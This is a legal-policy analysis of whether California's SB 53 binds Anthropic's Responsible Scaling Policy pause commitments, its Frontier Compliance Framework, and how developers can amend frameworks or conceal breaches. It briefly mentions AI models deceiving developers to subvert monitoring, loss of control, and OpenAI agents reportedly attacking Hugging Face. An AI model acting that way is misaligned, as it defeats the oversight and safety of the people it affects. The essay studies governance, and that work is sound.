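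Outsiders have already disagreed with Anthropic about one of these arguments. In its February 2026 risk report, the company argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument, with access to some unpublished material, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. This criticism is relevant because the first scenario depends on the quality of the argument, though METR did not find that the risk was high.

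A negative outside review would not by itself require Anthropic to pause. Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a risk report covers highly capable models and the company has removed important information from the public version. The Trust can also request a review. Reviewers may publish their disagreements, but the policy gives them no power to delay a model.

By contrast, Anthropic's promises about procedure are fairly precise. It says it will publish a risk report every three to six months and share the final, unredacted version with at least 200 employees. A court could check these promises against publication dates and a distribution list. In the second part of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that he would normally pay closer attention to the exact wording, but that version 3.0's fundamental design principle was flexibility. A judge asked to enforce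 the policy, however, would have to rely mostly on its wording.

### If the first scenario were law

Whether SB 53 reaches the RSP at all is a separate question. For the sake of the example, assume that it does and that Anthropic must comply with the first scenario as written. In March, the company finishes a model that some of its staff believe can do the work of its whole research team. In April, it starts training the next one, without a finished argument that catastrophic risk is under control. The Attorney General sues. He would have to prove roughly five things:

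1. **The model was highly capable.** Under the definition, this depends on what Anthropic concluded. If nobody with authority ever recorded that conclusion, the company could argue that the condition never applied. The Attorney General would have to persuade the court that Anthropic could not escape its promise by declining to decide. Even then, he would need experts to show that the model could replace the researchers at a competitive cost, or that progress had doubled.

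2. **Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model.** Developers keep their unreleased models secret, so Anthropic might honestly not know. One credible report about one rival could make the evidence unclear, and the policy gives no number of months for "soon". The less Anthropic knows about its competitors, the less likely it is to owe a delay.

3. **It had no strong argument that catastrophic risk was under control.** Anthropic would probably produce a long document, with the approval of its chief executive, and say that this was the argument. The Attorney General could call experts to say it was weak. The court would then have to decide whether "strong" means strong in the opinion of experts or of Anthropic, and the policy does not settle this.

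4. **It failed to delay development "as needed".** The company might say that the early months of a training run pose little danger and that it planned to finish the argument before the model became powerful. It might also say that it had postponed the release of the March model, and that this was all the delay the situation needed.

5. **It still believed it had a significant lead.** The promise ends when Anthropic stops believing this, whether or not the belief is correct. If a rival announced an impressive model in late March, the company could say that it changed its mind that day. A court might treat this as an exception that Anthropic has to prove, which would help the Attorney General, but the question would still be what the company believed.

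The Attorney General could lose the case if he failed to prove even one of these five elements. If he had an 80 percent chance of proving each, and the chances were independent, he would win about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The chances are not independent, because the same internal documents could prove several elements at once.

A plaintiff can sometimes prove that a condition was met even if it depends on what the company believed. The Attorney General would have a good case if he had a signed finding that the model had crossed the threshold, a board paper that put the nearest competitor a year behind, and an email with instructions for staff to start training before the safety argument was ready. Anthropic would struggle to convince a court that it believed the opposite of what it had told its board. Without documents like these, he would be asking a judge to overrule the company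 on questions that specialists disagree about.

### The pauses of autumn 2026

Anthropic delayed some of its work in 2026, though by its own account no highly capable model was involved. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had postponed pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the company had also pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Anthropic will not use a model that advances the frontier for research on future models in the first 14 days after training it.

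Amodei said Anthropic had delayed the training "proactively", not in response to any safety or security incident. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company is using the time to move technical staff to safety and security projects and set up computing systems that better protect its model weights. Amodei called the delays costly. Anthropic had listed its shares on the stock market less than two weeks earlier.

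These measures fall outside the two scenarios in which Anthropic promises to delay. Both scenarios require a highly capable model, and Anthropic had concluded earlier that month that Mythos 5.2 did not cross that threshold. The measures are closer to the statement in version 3.1 that the company would strongly consider pausing in other cases. They show that Anthropic will accept some delay without a legal duty, but not how it would behave if one of its formal conditions applied and it did not want to stop.

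*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay announcing the measures, described them as voluntary and unilateral steps that Anthropic hoped to formalize over time. Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development in general was "both infeasible and undesirable". He also wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Unlike the scenarios in Appendix A, that statement has no exception for what competitors do. He made the narrower promise that Anthropic would extend the delay of its next model if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Neither of these pause conditions is in version 3.4 of the RSP.

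## Which Anthropic document does SB 53 bind?

SB 53 probably does not require Anthropic to follow the RSP, which contains its promises of delay. On 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF). It said the FCF would "serve as our compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements", while the RSP would remain voluntary. Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

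If SB 53 covers only the FCF, Anthropic has a legal duty to pause only if the FCF contains its own pause condition or adopts the ones in the RSP. If it does neither, the company could break a promise in the RSP and still comply with the FCF. SB 53's rule against false statements about catastrophic risk applies to the RSP either way.

### How Anthropic separates the two documents

In version 3.4 of the RSP, Anthropic writes that it wants the policy to focus on its most central measures and will deal with other regulatory requirements in separate documents. In a footnote that mentions SB 53 by name, Anthropic explains that "catastrophic risk" in the RSP has its plain meaning of the most severe harms AI might cause, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. Where a law defines the term with specific thresholds, Anthropic handles it in "separate compliance frameworks".

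The split also lets Anthropic make ambitious promises in the RSP without giving the Attorney General a way to enforce them. That may or may not have been one of Anthropic's reasons for it.

Anthropic repeated the division in July 2026 on its Transparency Hub, a web page about its safety practices. The two documents differ as follows.

| | FCF | RSP |
|---|---|---|
| First published | December 2025 | September 2023 |
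| Role, according to Anthropic | Compliance with SB 53 and other regulatory requirements | Voluntary policy on what best practices should be |
| Risks covered | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; AI sabotage and loss of control; harmful manipulation | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development |
| Promises to delay | None in Anthropic's public summaries | Two, both for "highly capable" models |

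Both promises of delay in the RSP depend on automated AI research, which is not among the risks that Anthropic lists for the FCF. A pause condition in the FCF would therefore probably have a different trigger, such as a model's ability to help build a biological weapon. SB 53 gives Anthropic little reason to treat automated research as a separate risk, because the Act's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention it.

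The Act's definition does not mention harmful manipulation either. Anthropic did not list this risk when it introduced the FCF in December but had added it to its description of the FCF by July, perhaps to satisfy another regulator. California might not be able to enforce a clause that dealt only with manipulation, because the Act defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks.

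Anthropic has kept revising the FCF since it rewrote the RSP in February 2026. Zhu found that the FCF's changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from its trust portal, the website where it hosts the document, so readers can't check the changelog against the earlier texts. If one of those versions contained a promise to stop and a later one weakened it, outsiders would have to rely on the changelog to find out.

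### Does the FCF contain a pause condition?

Anthropic's public summaries of the FCF describe a tiered system for evaluating models and cover mitigations, the protection of model weights and the response to safety incidents. They don't mention any commitment to delay or stop training or deployment, but a summary could easily leave out such a clause. Only the full text of the current FCF could show whether it has one.

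Zhu's comparison of RSP versions 2.2 and 3.0 gives some indirect evidence about what the FCF contains. When a commitment was no longer in the RSP, he checked whether a companion document such as the FCF still contained it. He recorded one promise, to delete model weights "in the security context", as removed entirely, so he apparently did not find it in the FCF. Version 2.2 also promised to pause a training run if the model became too capable for the security in place. He traced that promise to a much weaker one in version 3.0, which applies when Anthropic has a significant lead. This is weaker evidence about the FCF, because he had less reason to look there once he had found a successor in the RSP.

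The FCF should at least discuss deployment decisions, which are among the Act's ten required topics. If Anthropic wrote there that it will not deploy a model above a certain threshold until its safeguards are adequate, that would be a legally binding pause condition. It would apply regardless of what competitors did, unless the FCF included an exception. If Anthropic wrote only that its executives consider the test results before each release, it would have to hold that review but could release the model whatever the results were.

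In version 2.2 of the RSP, Anthropic promised to develop plans for auditing its security program. It expected the plans to include independent checks of its risk assessments, sample-based audits of its controls, and regular testing by renowned outside experts. Version 3.0 dropped this passage. Zhu found its closest counterpart in version 2 of the FCF, which states that "security controls are regularly tested and independently reviewed". The new wording is less detailed, but because it is in the FCF, the Attorney General could seek a penalty if no independent party had reviewed the controls.

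Anthropic also promises in the FCF to publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update. SB 53 requires only the modified framework and a justification. By putting the changelog promise in its compliance document, Anthropic probably gave itself a legal duty that the legislature did not impose. A promise to pause would become binding in the same way if Anthropic put it in the FCF.

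The FCF could also make the RSP's pause conditions binding without repeating them. If Anthropic wrote in the FCF that it "decides whether to continue training in accordance with the RSP", a court could treat the relevant part of the RSP as part of the FCF under the doctrine of incorporation by reference. Merely mentioning where to find the RSP would not be enough.

Nothing in Anthropic's public summaries shows that the FCF incorporates the RSP. In December, Anthropic wrote that much of the FCF "reflects an evolution of practices we've followed for years" and then described the RSP. This explains where the FCF came from but does not adopt the RSP's rules. The same announcement also contrasts the two documents, so Anthropic probably did not mean to incorporate the whole RSP. The FCF might still refer to the RSP on a particular topic, such as who makes decisions about risk.

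### The argument that SB 53 covers the RSP too

The Attorney General could argue that the RSP is a frontier AI framework whatever Anthropic calls it. The Act defines a framework as documented protocols for dealing with catastrophic risks, and the RSP fits that definition well. The RSP sets out capability thresholds, safeguards, risk reports and the people who make the final decisions. The definition does not require a developer to have written the document for the state.

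The legislature also seems to have had documents like the RSP in mind when it found that frontier AI frameworks were already an industry best practice. Anthropic had no FCF when the legislature passed the bill. If the RSP was a frontier AI framework at that time, the Attorney General could argue that publishing the FCF did not change that.

Several of Anthropic's statements support this argument. When it endorsed the bill, Anthropic listed accountability for framework commitments among the bill's requirements and cited the RSP as an example of the practices the bill would formalize. In version 3.4 of the RSP, Anthropic writes that the policy "may serve some regulatory requirements". When it introduced version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that the company addresses laws such as SB 53 through public documentation "including" the FCF, which allows for other documents. The Transparency Hub lists the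 RSP and the FCF under "AI Safety Frameworks" and describes both as frameworks for mitigating potential catastrophic risks.

The footnote about catastrophic risk is a weaker defence than it looks. An existential threat would easily exceed the Act's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, so protocols against the worst harms also manage some of the risks the Act covers. The RSP's provisions on chemical and biological weapons correspond directly to one of the Act's categories. The link is weaker for the pause conditions, because automated research is not itself a catastrophic risk under the Act. But in those conditions Anthropic promises to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, and it treats automated research as dangerous partly because such research could make the other threats develop very quickly.

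Anthropic's best reply rests on the wording of the duty. SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with "a frontier AI framework" that describes its approach to all ten topics. Anthropic says it wrote the FCF to do this. It also says it did not design the RSP to be comprehensive, and version 3.4, for example, has no section on responding to critical safety incidents. If the FCF covers all ten topics, it is the one framework the Act requires, and Anthropic's duty to comply applies to it.

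The Attorney General could answer that courts often read a singular noun in a statute as including the plural. But the definition is so broad that a manual for testing biological risks and an internal plan for protecting model weights might also count as "documented technical and organizational protocols". On that reading, Anthropic would have to publish every document that met the definition, and a minor departure from any of them could be a breach. The legislature is very unlikely to have intended that, particularly since it let developers redact sensitive information from what they publish.

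Each side also has a policy argument. If SB 53 covered every voluntary safety policy, companies would have good reason to stop publishing promises that go beyond the law. But if it covers only the document a company selects, the company can publicize its most demanding promises while being legally accountable only for the easier ones. In December, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon "these commitments" as competition intensified. The phrase referred to transparency practices, not to pausing, and Anthropic later changed the RSP openly. A reader could still reasonably have concluded that the law would hold Anthropic to its existing safety promises.

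Anthropic probably has the better argument. The Act requires one complete framework and lets the developer write it, and Anthropic has clearly identified the FCF as that document. The Attorney General would have a stronger case if the FCF omitted some of the required topics, because he could then argue that Anthropic's actual framework consisted of both the FCF and the RSP. He might also use the RSP as evidence of what Anthropic meant by a vague term in the FCF.

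The answer matters most for the first weeks of 2026. Until 24 February, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contained the older commitment, which applied regardless of what competitors did. If SB 53 covers the RSP, California law required Anthropic to keep that much broader commitment for almost eight weeks. If the Act covers only the FCF, its duty to comply never applied to that commitment.

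### False statements about catastrophic risk

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its management (section 22757.12(e), in AGORA's copy), regardless of which document is the framework. The ban can apply to statements in the RSP, a system card, an interview, or an essay such as the one in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely.

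For Anthropic, the part of the rule about compliance with a developer's own framework mainly concerns the FCF. That part will apply often, because a large developer must publish a summary of the steps it took under its framework whenever it deploys a new frontier model.

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* recommended a narrower rule than SB 53's. It would have made it illegal for a laboratory to lie about compliance with its framework, so that enforcement would focus on "purposeful misconduct". SB 53 covers statements about risk management in general, and a false statement can violate it even if the speaker did not intend to lie. The Act exempts a statement only if it was made in good faith *and* was reasonable under the circumstances. If a manager announced that a model had failed every test of its ability to help with biological weapons, and engineers discovered a week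 later that the tests were faulty, the exemption would probably protect the company. It probably would not if the engineers had reported the fault before the announcement and the manager had ignored them.

A promise is harder to prove false than a statement of fact, because a company can sincerely promise to do something and later decide against it. California law has long treated a promise made with no intention of keeping it as a form of deceit. A court would probably reason similarly here and ask what Anthropic intended when it made the promise, not just whether Anthropic kept it.

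Suppose that in March Anthropic publishes a version of the RSP that repeats its promise to delay when it has a significant lead. In June, it has a highly capable model, a clear lead and no strong safety argument, but it releases the model anyway.

| What the evidence shows | False statement or change of plan? |
|---|---|
| Executives meant to keep the promise in March but decided in June that a delay would cost too much. | Change of plan. The promise was sincere when Anthropic made it. |
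| Executives had agreed in February that they would never delay a model. | False statement. Anthropic published a promise it did not intend to keep. |
| Executives decided in April not to delay but left the RSP unchanged on the website until June. | Unclear. Anthropic could argue that it made the statement in March, when it was true. The Attorney General could argue that a company keeps making a statement for as long as it publishes it. |
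| In June, the system card states that the model is not highly capable, although executives had concluded that it was. | False statement about a fact, and the easiest of these cases to prove. |

The last case matters because the RSP's promises to delay depend on what Anthropic concludes about its models. The company says it will publish risk reports that discuss whether it believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds. If its executives privately believed it had, they could not lawfully publish a report saying it had not.

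Anthropic warns that the RSP, which it calls a "living document," may change, and concedes that it will often have to use its judgment about whether a pause condition applies. These warnings protect Anthropic to some extent, because they make it harder to argue that its promises misled anyone about how firm they were, but they would not excuse a promise it never intended to keep.

A statement can also mislead by leaving out something important. In version 2.0 of the RSP, from October 2024, Anthropic replaced its original commitment to pause with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if it could not immediately put the next level of safeguards in place. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision. In the changelog, Anthropic said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

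This happened long before SB 53 took effect, so it could not have violated the Act. If Anthropic did the same today, the Attorney General could argue that the changelog's reassuring summary concealed a weaker promise. Anthropic could reply that any interim measures approved by its executives had to provide the same level of assurance as the safeguards they replaced. That is a reasonable basis for saying that the commitment was still in place, so Anthropic would probably qualify for the good-faith exemption.

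The rule against false statements therefore doesn't require Anthropic to pause. The company can publicly withdraw a promise in the RSP before releasing the model, as it did with its broader commitment in February 2026. But it cannot lawfully abandon a pause condition in secret while still assuring the public that it will follow it.

### What other developers chose

OpenAI may have split its documents too. It has published a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its older Preparedness Framework, which contains its conditions for deploying models with "High" and "Critical" capabilities. Zhu dates the newer document to thirteen months after version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, or about May 2026. He does not report whether it contains a pause condition or whether OpenAI calls it its SB 53 framework, so it is unclear whether OpenAI has moved its deployment conditions outside SB 53's scope,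 as Anthropic apparently has.

SB 53 had already applied for several months by May, so OpenAI needed a compliant framework before the new document existed. It probably used the Preparedness Framework, unless it had published something else for the purpose. If it did use the Preparedness Framework, SB 53 would have required OpenAI to follow the deployment conditions in it.

Microsoft appears to have adapted its existing framework instead. It had promised to discuss possible improvements to the document every six months. In February 2026, it changed this to at least every twelve months, which it described in its changelog as aligning the schedule "with regulatory obligations". SB 53 requires an annual review. Zhu judged that Microsoft had weakened, removed or relocated nine of the 13 existing commitments it materially changed in this revision, though the law may not have caused the changes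 other than the new schedule.

If a company uses a single document, the public and the Attorney General can hold it to the same promises. But the company also has a reason to reduce those promises to what the law requires, as Microsoft did with its review schedule. Anthropic's use of separate documents removes some of that pressure from the RSP but makes the promises there much harder to enforce.

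Neither approach has prevented companies from weakening or dropping their commitments to pause. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, but that all except xAI had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. In 2026, for example, Meta changed its response to a model that reaches its "high" risk threshold from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". If Meta uses this revised framework to comply with SB 53, the Attorney General can enforce only the newer, weaker condition for future releases.

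## Can a company change its framework to avoid a breach?

A large developer can avoid most breaches of its framework by changing the framework first. SB 53 requires it to publish any material modification and give a reason, but gives nobody the power to refuse the change. A developer that breaks its framework and rewrites it afterwards has probably already committed a breach.

### What the Act requires

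Section 22757.12(b), in AGORA's copy of the Act, requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", which leaves the developer to decide whether to change anything. If the developer makes a material modification, it must clearly and conspicuously publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days.

Neither rule prevents a developer from weakening its framework. No state official has to approve the new text, and the developer doesn't have to announce a change before making it. The Act also sets no standard for the justification, so "we have found a better way to run these tests" would be enough, and so, apparently, would "this requirement was delaying our products". But a developer that wrote only "we have updated our framework" would have given no justification, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty for failure to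 publish a compliant document.

The Act doesn't define a material modification of a framework, so the developer first judges whether an edit is material. A company can change when a pause condition applies by redefining a term, without changing the promise itself. In April 2026, Anthropic rewrote the RSP's definition of automated AI research, on which both of the policy's promises to delay depend. On its web page about the policy, Anthropic called this a minor update that did not significantly change the substance, but in the policy's changelog it wrote that the update involved "some substantive changes". If a developer made a similar edit to its SB 53 framework and considered it immaterial, it might publish the new text without justification. The Attorney General would then have to show that the edit was material.

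A developer can make its own framework harder to change. One of the ten topics the framework must cover is how the developer revisits and updates it. If the developer writes there that only the board can approve changes, a change by the chief executive alone would breach the framework.

Anthropic says that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the RSP, and that the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company publishes each new version by the day it takes effect. The Trust cannot veto changes, although Anthropic says that the Trust can over time appoint a majority of the board.

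But these rules are in the voluntary document. Anthropic's public summaries of the FCF do not state who must approve changes to it or when they take effect.

### A change on day 0 and a release on day 5

The 30-day period allows a developer to change its framework before telling the public. Suppose a developer's published framework bars it from deploying a model with a certain capability unless an outside laboratory has tested the model's safeguards. The laboratory is running late, and the developer does not want to wait.

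| Date | What the developer does | What its website shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March (day 0) | The board adds "where practicable" to the clause. | The old clause |
| 6 March (day 5) | The developer releases the model without the outside test. | The old clause |
| 31 March (day 30) | The developer publishes the new clause and a justification. | The new clause |

The developer met the publication deadline. Its compliance with its framework depends on which clause applied on 6 March, and the Act has no provision that settles this.

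The developer would argue that the new clause took effect when the board adopted it. The Act defines a framework as "documented" protocols, and the board had documented the change. The Act also treats the modification as coming first, with publication up to 30 days later. If the old text remained binding until publication, the legislature would hardly have needed a deadline, because developers would have every reason to publish new rules at once in order to use them. The developer could also argue on safety grounds that a company that discovers a new way to steal model weights should be able to change its security rules that day, without first preparing a public document.

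The Attorney General would argue that the old clause governed until 31 March. SB 53 requires a developer to write, implement, comply with and publish "a frontier AI framework", which suggests that the developer must follow the same document the public can read. On the developer's reading, the public could never be sure that a published framework was still in force, and a developer accused of a breach could produce an amendment that nobody outside the company had seen. The legislature's stated aim of more transparency and its instruction to courts to construe the Act liberally both favour the Attorney General.

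The developer's reading probably fits the words of the modification rule slightly better. The Attorney General's reading fits the purpose of the Act much better, and a court could reasonably adopt it. Even if the court adopted the developer's reading, the developer would need reliable evidence, such as dated board minutes, that it changed the clause before the release.

The developer would also have a problem with what it told the public on 6 March. Its transparency report for the model would have to summarize how far outside evaluators were involved and what other steps it took to fulfil its framework. If the report said the developer had followed its framework, anyone who read the old clause on its website would conclude that an outside laboratory had tested the safeguards. The Attorney General could call that statement misleading even if the new clause was in force. To rely on the good-faith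 exemption, the developer would have to show that it was reasonable to leave readers with the old clause.

A careful developer would avoid the dispute by publishing the new clause on the morning of 6 March, an hour before the release. It would then have followed the framework in force under any interpretation. The 30-day gap therefore matters less than the absence of any rule against weakening a clause to keep a particular model from breaching it.

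### Changes after the conduct

The case is different if the developer releases the model on 6 March and changes the clause on 10 March. It had a duty to follow the old clause when it released the model, and it failed to. The developer might argue that the penalty applies to a company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and that its own framework is now the amended one. A court would be very unlikely to accept this, since any developer could then escape a penalty by amending its framework after the Attorney General sued. The FTC, for comparison, has treated some retroactive changes to privacy policies as unfair in themselves.

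Before SB 53 existed, Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days late, then doubled the permitted interval in the next version of its RSP, explaining that it wanted to avoid rushed testing. In one domain, it had also not designed its tests to establish a safety margin mentioned in the policy, which was meant to allow for a sixfold increase in scale. The new version replaced that margin with a more general requirement. Had the RSP been a framework under SB 53, the new rules would have applied only to later evaluations, and the earlier round would still have missed its deadline.

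OpenAI's conduct in 2026 may raise the same issue. Axios reported in August that the company would rewrite its safety rules after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. If OpenAI's framework required precautions that the company did not take in July, new rules would not undo that breach, because they would apply only to its later conduct.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI has changed its framework since then. On 10 September, ConductAtlas (2026), a service that monitors companies' published policies, detected an edit to the web page for OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, but the edit changed only the formatting. The page has just eight sentences, so OpenAI could change the full document without changing the page.

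Amendments are especially useful to a company that wants to escape a pause condition, because a pause is a continuing obligation. A company that fails to run a required pre-release test cannot fix that after release, but a promise to stop training "until our security is adequate" applies only until the condition is met or the promise is withdrawn. A company could learn on Monday that its model had crossed the threshold and stop training that afternoon. If the board deleted the promise on Wednesday, the company could publish the new text and resume training on Thursday, having complied with its framework throughout.

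If the company had kept training on Monday and Tuesday, Wednesday's amendment would have ended the breach, but the company would still have been in breach on those two days. Similarly, if a court ordered a company to pause and the order depended on the framework, the company might try to escape the order by amending the framework.

### How often these documents change

Anthropic has published nine versions of the RSP since September 2023. The first lasted almost 13 months. The five most recent took effect within 134 days in 2026, according to the changelog in version 3.4.

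| RSP version | Effective | Main changes | Days until the next version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Rewrote the policy and dropped the broader pause commitment | 37 |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Redefined the threshold for automated research; stated that Anthropic may also pause in other cases | 27 |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers | 27 |
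| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons; changed the rules for extra reports on individual models | 43 |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Redefined the threshold for automated research again; changed who sees unredacted reports; required Anthropic to disclose redactions | n/a |

SB 53's modification rule did not apply to these changes if the FCF is Anthropic's only compliance document. But versions 3.1 and 3.2 each lasted 27 days, less than the 30 days that SB 53 allows for publishing a material modification. A developer that revised the framework that SB 53 requires at that pace could replace a version before the deadline for publishing it. The Act would still seem to require the developer to publish each material modification, but the public might first read a version after the developer had stopped using it.

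Not all of the changes weakened the policy. Version 3.2 gave the Trust more power to have outsiders check Anthropic's work. In version 3.4, Anthropic promised to share fully unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff, explaining that some information was too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company. It also promised to tell the public whenever it redacted part of a report.

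Mixed revisions like this are a good argument against a simple ban on weakening frameworks, because someone would have to decide whether version 3.4 was weaker overall. A company that could never withdraw a promise would also be slower to make one. The legislature could have avoided much of this difficulty with a narrower ban, such as one that let developers weaken a clause for future models but not for a model that had already triggered it.

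The FCF was on its fourth version by July 2026, and Anthropic has withdrawn the first three. The company keeps much better public records of its voluntary documents. Its RSP page lists every earlier version up to the date of the page, several with a marked-up comparison. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording of safety goals that the company has completed or changed. For example, it gives the dates when Anthropic set, completed and removed a goal for finding weaknesses in its safeguards against biological and chemical misuse.

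SB 53 requires a developer to publish its modified framework but does not expressly require it to keep earlier versions online. This makes it harder for outsiders to show a breach. To check whether Anthropic followed the FCF in February 2026, they would need the text from February, because the current version may differ.

### Clauses that loosen when rivals do

If a framework already lets a developer relax its safeguards, the developer can do so without amending the framework. Anthropic's older pause commitment had such an exception in a footnote, so it was less absolute than its main text suggested.

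GovAI traced how Anthropic widened that exception. In the first RSP, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that an imminent global catastrophe was likely, when AI could help stop them. From the second version on, the condition was much easier to meet. Anthropic said it might reduce its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. It would then also make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate the risk.

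Under Version 3.0, Anthropic promises less by default than it did before, and it will go further only if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

Under SB 53, an exception of this kind is in one respect more useful to a developer than the freedom to amend its framework. A developer that amends its framework has to publish the new text and explain the change, but this rule does not apply when it uses an exception, because the text stays the same. The developer would still have to publish a transparency report if it released a new model, but the Act would not require any public announcement if it used the exception to continue a training run.

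The Attorney General could still question whether the exception applied. Under a clause like the one in Anthropic's second version, he would have to show that no rival was about to cross the threshold with weaker safeguards, but rivals keep that information secret. GovAI also warned that if a company kept a strict pause commitment and relied on its exception, it would have a reason to argue that it was adding little to the overall risk, even when this was untrue.

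Anthropic's public summaries of the FCF do not mention an exception based on competitors' actions. If the FCF has one, the company could weaken its safeguards in response to a competitor without changing the FCF.

### Can a developer abandon a commitment quietly?

The modification rule supports Anthropic's claim that commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" under SB 53, at least when the commitments are in a framework and the change is material. The rule does not stop a developer from abandoning them openly, as critics such as Americans for Responsible Innovation have pointed out.

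Mowshowitz made a similar point about version 3.0 of the RSP. He wrote that the policy ultimately rests on trust because Anthropic "can change the contents at any time", and he advised readers to treat it as a plan. The FCF is a stronger commitment than the RSP because Anthropic has a legal duty to follow it while it is in force, but Anthropic can change the FCF too.

A company can also publish a change without drawing attention to it. In 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic might have abandoned an early promise about its next tier of safeguards, ASL-4, when it released Claude 4 Opus. The web page listing the RSP's versions did not highlight the change. After hearing from Anthropic, Obsolete added that the page linked to a marked-up comparison that covered the change.

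For version 2.1, Anthropic's RSP page mentions a new commitment to reconsider all the capability thresholds whenever the company upgrades its safeguards. The policy's changelog adds that Anthropic dropped an older commitment to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, which it said added unnecessary complexity. If a developer disclosed a change this way under SB 53, the Attorney General could argue that a justification in a linked file was not "clear and conspicuous". The developer could reply that it had published both the new text and its reasons, and that the Act doesn't require a press release.

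Publicity has some effect even when it does not prevent a change. After Anthropic released version 3.0, almost all mainstream coverage described the company as abandoning or walking back its core safety promises, according to Mowshowitz. GovAI found that some people had lost trust in Anthropic's commitments. Anthropic still made the change, but it had to defend its reasons, and employees, customers and legislators could judge them. SB 53 requires the same openness from large developers that would prefer to change their frameworks without telling anyone.

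The justification also has to be truthful. A developer might write that it dropped outside testing because no qualified laboratory was available, when its emails show that one had offered to start the next day. That would be a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty even though the amendment itself was lawful. A developer that weakens a clause for commercial reasons therefore has to say so or risk a violation. It could instead give a reason too vague to be false, such as "to reflect our evolving understanding of risk", which the Act does not clearly forbid.

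## How would a breach be found and proved?

SB 53 requires a public report about a model only when the developer deploys it, so a developer that promised to stop training can break that promise months before it has to tell the public anything.

Suppose a developer's framework contains this clause: "If a model in training crosses our threshold for cyberattacks, we will stop training it until our new security controls are in place." On 2 February, a test shows that a model has crossed the threshold. The controls are not ready, but the developer keeps training the model. It finishes the controls on 20 April and releases the model on 15 September. The breach lasts 11 weeks and ends almost five months before the release.

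### What the developer has to report

The public would first read about the model in the transparency report of 15 September. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires the developer to summarize its risk assessments and the steps it took to follow its framework, but not to list the steps it skipped. The report could truthfully state that the model had crossed the threshold and that the new controls were in place, without giving the dates. If it also stated that the developer had followed its framework throughout, that statement would be false and a separate violation. The Attorney General could call the report misleading for leaving out the 11 weeks, but he would first have to know about them.

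SB 53 doesn't require a transparency report for every model. A developer that trains a model only for its own engineers doesn't "deploy" it under the Act, so it doesn't have to publish a report, even if that model helps build the next one. A new version of an existing model requires a report only if the developer has substantially modified the model, and the developer's own framework describes how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

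The Office of Emergency Services (OES) might hear something sooner, because large developers send it summaries of their internal-use risk assessments. If the developer reported at the end of each quarter, a summary would arrive around 31 March, during the breach. If it had set a six-month schedule instead, and that counted as reasonable, OES might hear nothing until the end of June.

Even the March summary might not cover the training run, because the Act's definition of catastrophic risk lists the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, which suggests that developing a model is different from using it. If engineers were already using an unfinished version to write code, the developer would have to summarize any assessment of the risk from that use. But someone at OES would still have to compare the summary with the framework and realize that training should have stopped.

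That person could not sue, because only the Attorney General can, and the Act does not clearly provide a way for him to get the summary. OES must limit access to "personnel with a specific need to know". The Act expressly allows OES to share incident reports and employees' reports with other state agencies, but that provision does not mention internal-use summaries. OES could reasonably conclude that a state lawyer investigating a breach needs to see the summaries, though the lawyer would probably have to suspect a breach before asking. The public cannot request the summaries either, because they are exempt from the California Public Records Act. The July 2025 version of the bill would have required developers to publish their internal-use assessments.

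A critical safety incident report would be even less likely to reveal the missed pause. The Act defines four kinds of incident:

- access to model weights, or changes to or theft of them, without authorization and with death or bodily injury as a result;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

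The list of critical safety incidents does not include continuing to train a model after it reaches a threshold. If thieves copied the weights in March because the new controls were missing, and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft to OES as a critical safety incident.

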